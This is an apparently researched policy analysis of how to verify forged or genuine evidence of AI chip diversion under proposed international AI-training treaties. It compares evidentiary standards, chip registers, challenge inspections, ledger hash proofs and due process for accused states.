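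These rules are guidance. In *Resolution 1732* (2006), the UN Security Council took note of the report "with interest" and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note of it too. The *Compendium* of a later review of UN sanctions records that some experts considered the report useful guidance on standards of evidence. Representatives of the expert groups also wanted clear, published methods, partly so that governments would feel safer sharing information with the groups.

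| Decision | Standard | What invoices alone could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction in a US criminal trial | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt | A search warrant, perhaps a charge |
| Entity List | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | A listing, if officials believe them |
| International Court of Justice, exceptionally grave charge | Evidence that is "fully conclusive" | Almost nothing |
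| International Court of Justice, lesser breach | A high level of certainty appropriate to the allegation | Very little without goods or witnesses |
| UN panel of experts | Verified, genuine documents and site visits where possible, otherwise several independent sources | A lead to investigate |

A forged trail would be most dangerous in a listing decision, because officials can act on suspicion and the accused has no chance to reply first. The committee could reduce that danger with little effort by asking the seller and the carrier for their own copies before relying on leaked papers.

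### What proposed AI agreements provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on large AI training runs. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

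The proposed treaty would create records that checkers now lack. States would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state would give a central technical body a register of these chips, listing their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. States would announce each transfer at least 14 days ahead, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. The technical body could require chain-of-custody records, and inspectors could compare inventories with the chips in the facility. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction, so a state could not hide chips by writing them off.

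The Johor invoice lists 512 chips, 32 times the 16-chip threshold. Under this treaty, a lawful sale of that size would leave an advance notice, an approval and an entry in Malaysia's register. A forger who copied real serial numbers onto an invoice would risk choosing machines that inspectors had recently seen in Ohio.

The register would help much less with chips smuggled before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If someone accused another state of holding 512 of them, the register might have no entry to contradict the claim.

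Accusations involving small numbers of chips would also depend heavily on documents and informants. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and electricity data as very useful for verifying clusters of 10,000 H100s, but list neither as useful for clusters of 100. For clusters of that size, they rate supply-chain records, inspections, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers highest for international verification. A forger could try to use any of these except inspections to deceive an examiner.

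The treaty would let states submit intelligence and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the governing council approved, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

The treaty's articles do not explain how to decide whether a document is genuine, or set a penalty for submitting a forged one. They protect whistleblowers who act in good faith, and they mention falsified declarations by the state under inspection. The closest they come to addressing false accusations is a right to complain about the misuse of "protective actions", which can include seizing chips or attacking a data centre. A state could take these actions as a last resort if it had "credible evidence" of a serious violation,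 but the treaty does not define "credible evidence". The council would review each action but would not have to approve it first. A forged trail that seemed credible for a week could therefore lead to an attack, and discovering the forgery later would not undo the damage.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also concentrates on catching states that cheat. Its executive summary favours counting chips, installing cameras and tracking the supply chain, and does not discuss planted evidence. But one weakness the paper identifies could help a false accuser. Servers in known places could estimate a chip's location by sending it messages and timing its replies, which the chip would produce using a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. An owner might do this to hide a chip, but someone with a stolen key and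 a device in the accused country could also make the chip appear to be there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, deals with false accusations more directly. Its executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous or abusive. After an inspection, the council can consider whether the accuser abused the right to request it and should pay some of the cost.

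The proposed AI treaty has no such provision. It also reverses the convention's voting rule, so an inspection would go ahead only if every council member agreed. The first members would be the United States and China, and either could block a visit to its own sites. The treaty also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state unless the council changes the number, so false leads could use up visits that inspectors needed for real ones. A future treaty could borrow the convention's rule on abusive requests and add a duty to hand over the original documents.

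### Getting access to the records

An examiner would need records from companies and governments that may have no duty to help. Nvidia and Supermicro are in California and Dell is in Texas, so an American court can order them to produce files, but an international examiner has no such power. Customs files belong to governments, and US law keeps export declarations confidential unless officials decide that secrecy would harm the national interest. Buyers have good commercial reasons to hide how many chips they own and what they paid.

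Customs services already have one limited channel for checking each other's records. Under the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, a member with reasonable grounds to doubt a declaration can ask another member for its matching declaration and for the invoice, packing list and bill of lading as filed. The other member should reply within 90 days if possible, but can forbid use of the information in court or in any non-customs proceeding without its written permission. Singapore and Malaysia could use this channel to check the Johor invoice, but an examiner would need their permission to use the answer in a dispute over X's chips.

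A neutral registry would avoid most of these requests, because companies would report each sale and transfer before any dispute began. The examiner could look up a machine without alerting its seller. But the registry would be a valuable target for spies and commercial rivals, since it would reveal every large buyer's purchases. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' treaty would be less neutral than its name suggests, because it would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. A cloud company in Brazil might reasonably refuse to report its purchases on those terms.

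Limited queries by serial number would expose much less, because the manufacturer would answer only about the machines on the examiner's list. A treaty would have to cap the number of queries, or a rival could use them to map the company's customers. The method doesn't work if the disputed papers contain no serial numbers, as with the Johor invoice, which has only a one-line description.

A manufacturer could prove that it had not changed its answer to suit its government. Each month, it could sort its ledger entries by serial number, hash each one, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remained. It would publish that hash instead of a hash of the whole ledger taken at once. To show later that a ledger of a million entries contained a particular one, the company would give the examiner that entry and about 20 hashes. The examiner could recompute the published hash from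 these without seeing the other entries. To show that a serial number was absent, the company would reveal the two entries on either side of where it would have appeared. This proof of absence works only if an auditor has checked that the entries are sorted.

In a sealed review, experts who have promised confidentiality would read the files on the company's or customs service's premises and report only their conclusions. They could look at emails, refunds and cancelled orders, which a serial-number query would miss. In the Thailand case, for example, they would have found that the sale had collapsed. But the accused cannot easily answer evidence it has not seen. In 2013 the European Union's highest court ruled against the sanctions listing of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the EU authorities had produced no evidence for allegations he denied. Experts could reduce this problem by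 giving X a summary of the relevant entries, with other customers' names removed.

Serial-number queries are the best first step in checking a disputed trail because companies could accept them soonest and would reveal little by answering them. Sealed review takes more effort but is worth it for the few records that connect the sale to X. A registry would be better than either for future chips, but only if companies and governments trusted its host, and it would take years to cover most of the chips in use.

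### A sequence for examining a trail

No body now follows exactly the sequence below. It is a synthesis of methods that courts, weapons inspectors and customs services use separately.

1. **Obtain the originals and their history.** The accuser hands over the paper originals or native files, explains who has held them, and lets the examiner see the rest of the collection. On the same day, the examiner asks every company and bank named in the papers to preserve its records.
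2. **Ask each counterparty for its copy.** The seller, forwarder, carrier and banks receive only a reference number and a date. If they saw the disputed version, a dishonest one could alter its own copy to match.
3. **Query the makers and customs services separately.** None of them learns what the others have answered. The examiner mixes control numbers into the queries.
4. **Hear the accused.** X receives the allegation, the papers behind it and a deadline. It can supply genuine signatures and letterheads, of the kind that the IAEA used to test the Niger letters, and can say where its officials and chips were on the relevant dates.
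5. **Inspect.** The examiner uses the earlier answers to choose a site and the machines to look for, then reads the serial numbers from the hardware.

The accused comes fourth because a guilty state that heard the allegation first could warn its suppliers. X should still have a chance to respond before the inspection, since it may have a record that makes it unnecessary.

The examiner should publish separate findings on whether the records are genuine and whether the chips were diverted, because a forged invoice may accompany a real diversion. Either finding could be inconclusive. The examination should continue even if the accuser withdraws the records, so that it does not end as Qatar's case against Bahrain did, without a ruling on who forged the documents.

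### Urgency, secret sources and refusal

A banned training run could finish while an examiner waits for replies. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit at which their treaty would ban a training run. At the same rate, 512 H100s would need about 23 days. A customs service that took the full 90 days to answer would reply about two months after the run had finished. A court can take much longer, and the International Court of Justice took seven years to decide the case against Myanmar.

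The first three steps could be much faster if companies agreed in advance to answer within days. For the fourth, the proposed AI treaty would already require an accused state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

Inspection may also have to come earlier. Sixty-four servers would fit on one or two lorries, so if the accusation names a building, X could empty it during four rounds of correspondence. The examiner could immediately ask for guards or cameras at the exits and inspect as soon as X had replied. But if inspections come early, someone could forge a trail to get foreign inspectors into a rival's military laboratory, so the inspectors should look only for the machines in the allegation and take away only serial numbers.

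In the meantime, other states should require stronger evidence for actions they cannot undo. They could suspend deliveries to Tanjung Lark on fairly weak evidence, because they could resume them a month later. An attack on a data centre needs far stronger proof than the three successful checks in the earlier probability example, which still left a 19% chance that the sale had never happened.

Evidence from secret sources is harder to check. An accuser whose spy copied an invoice may refuse to hand over the original file, because it could reveal which computer it came from. The accuser could instead provide only details that others can check, such as the waybill number, date and serial numbers. If the airline and the manufacturer confirmed these details, the examiner would not have to rely on the spy for them. Unless an independent record also linked the chips to the alleged final buyer, the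 examiner should report that the sale was confirmed but the final buyer was not.

Scher and colleagues' treaty could put whistleblowers at risk. One paragraph requires the technical body to protect their identities, but another forbids it from withholding any information from the United States or China. The two rules would conflict if a Chinese engineer reported hidden chips in China, or an American engineer reported some in the United States. The treaty should say that the rule protecting whistleblowers' identities prevails.

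An accused state may also refuse access. BIS can put a company on the Entity List solely for blocking an end-use check and, under some conditions, even when the company's government was responsible for the obstruction. That approach suits a licensing agency, which only has to decide whether to keep sending goods. But it would be unfair to treat a refusal as proof that X has the servers, because an innocent military laboratory also has secrets to protect.

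The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In its first case, decided in 1949, Britain accused Albania of knowing about mines in Albanian waters that had killed British sailors. The court held that Albania's control of the area did not prove that it knew. But a state's control of its territory can prevent others from collecting direct proof, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. Britain also refused to produce its own naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from this.

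X's refusal would be more informative if the examiner had offered a visit that protected X's secrets, because X would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access. The host can cover sensitive equipment, switch off screens and limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random. An inspector looking for 64 servers could accept all of these limits and still read the serial numbers. A treaty could set the consequence of refusal in advance, such as a halt to new chip deliveries until X allowed the visit, and reserve heavier penalties for a breach that the examiner had established.
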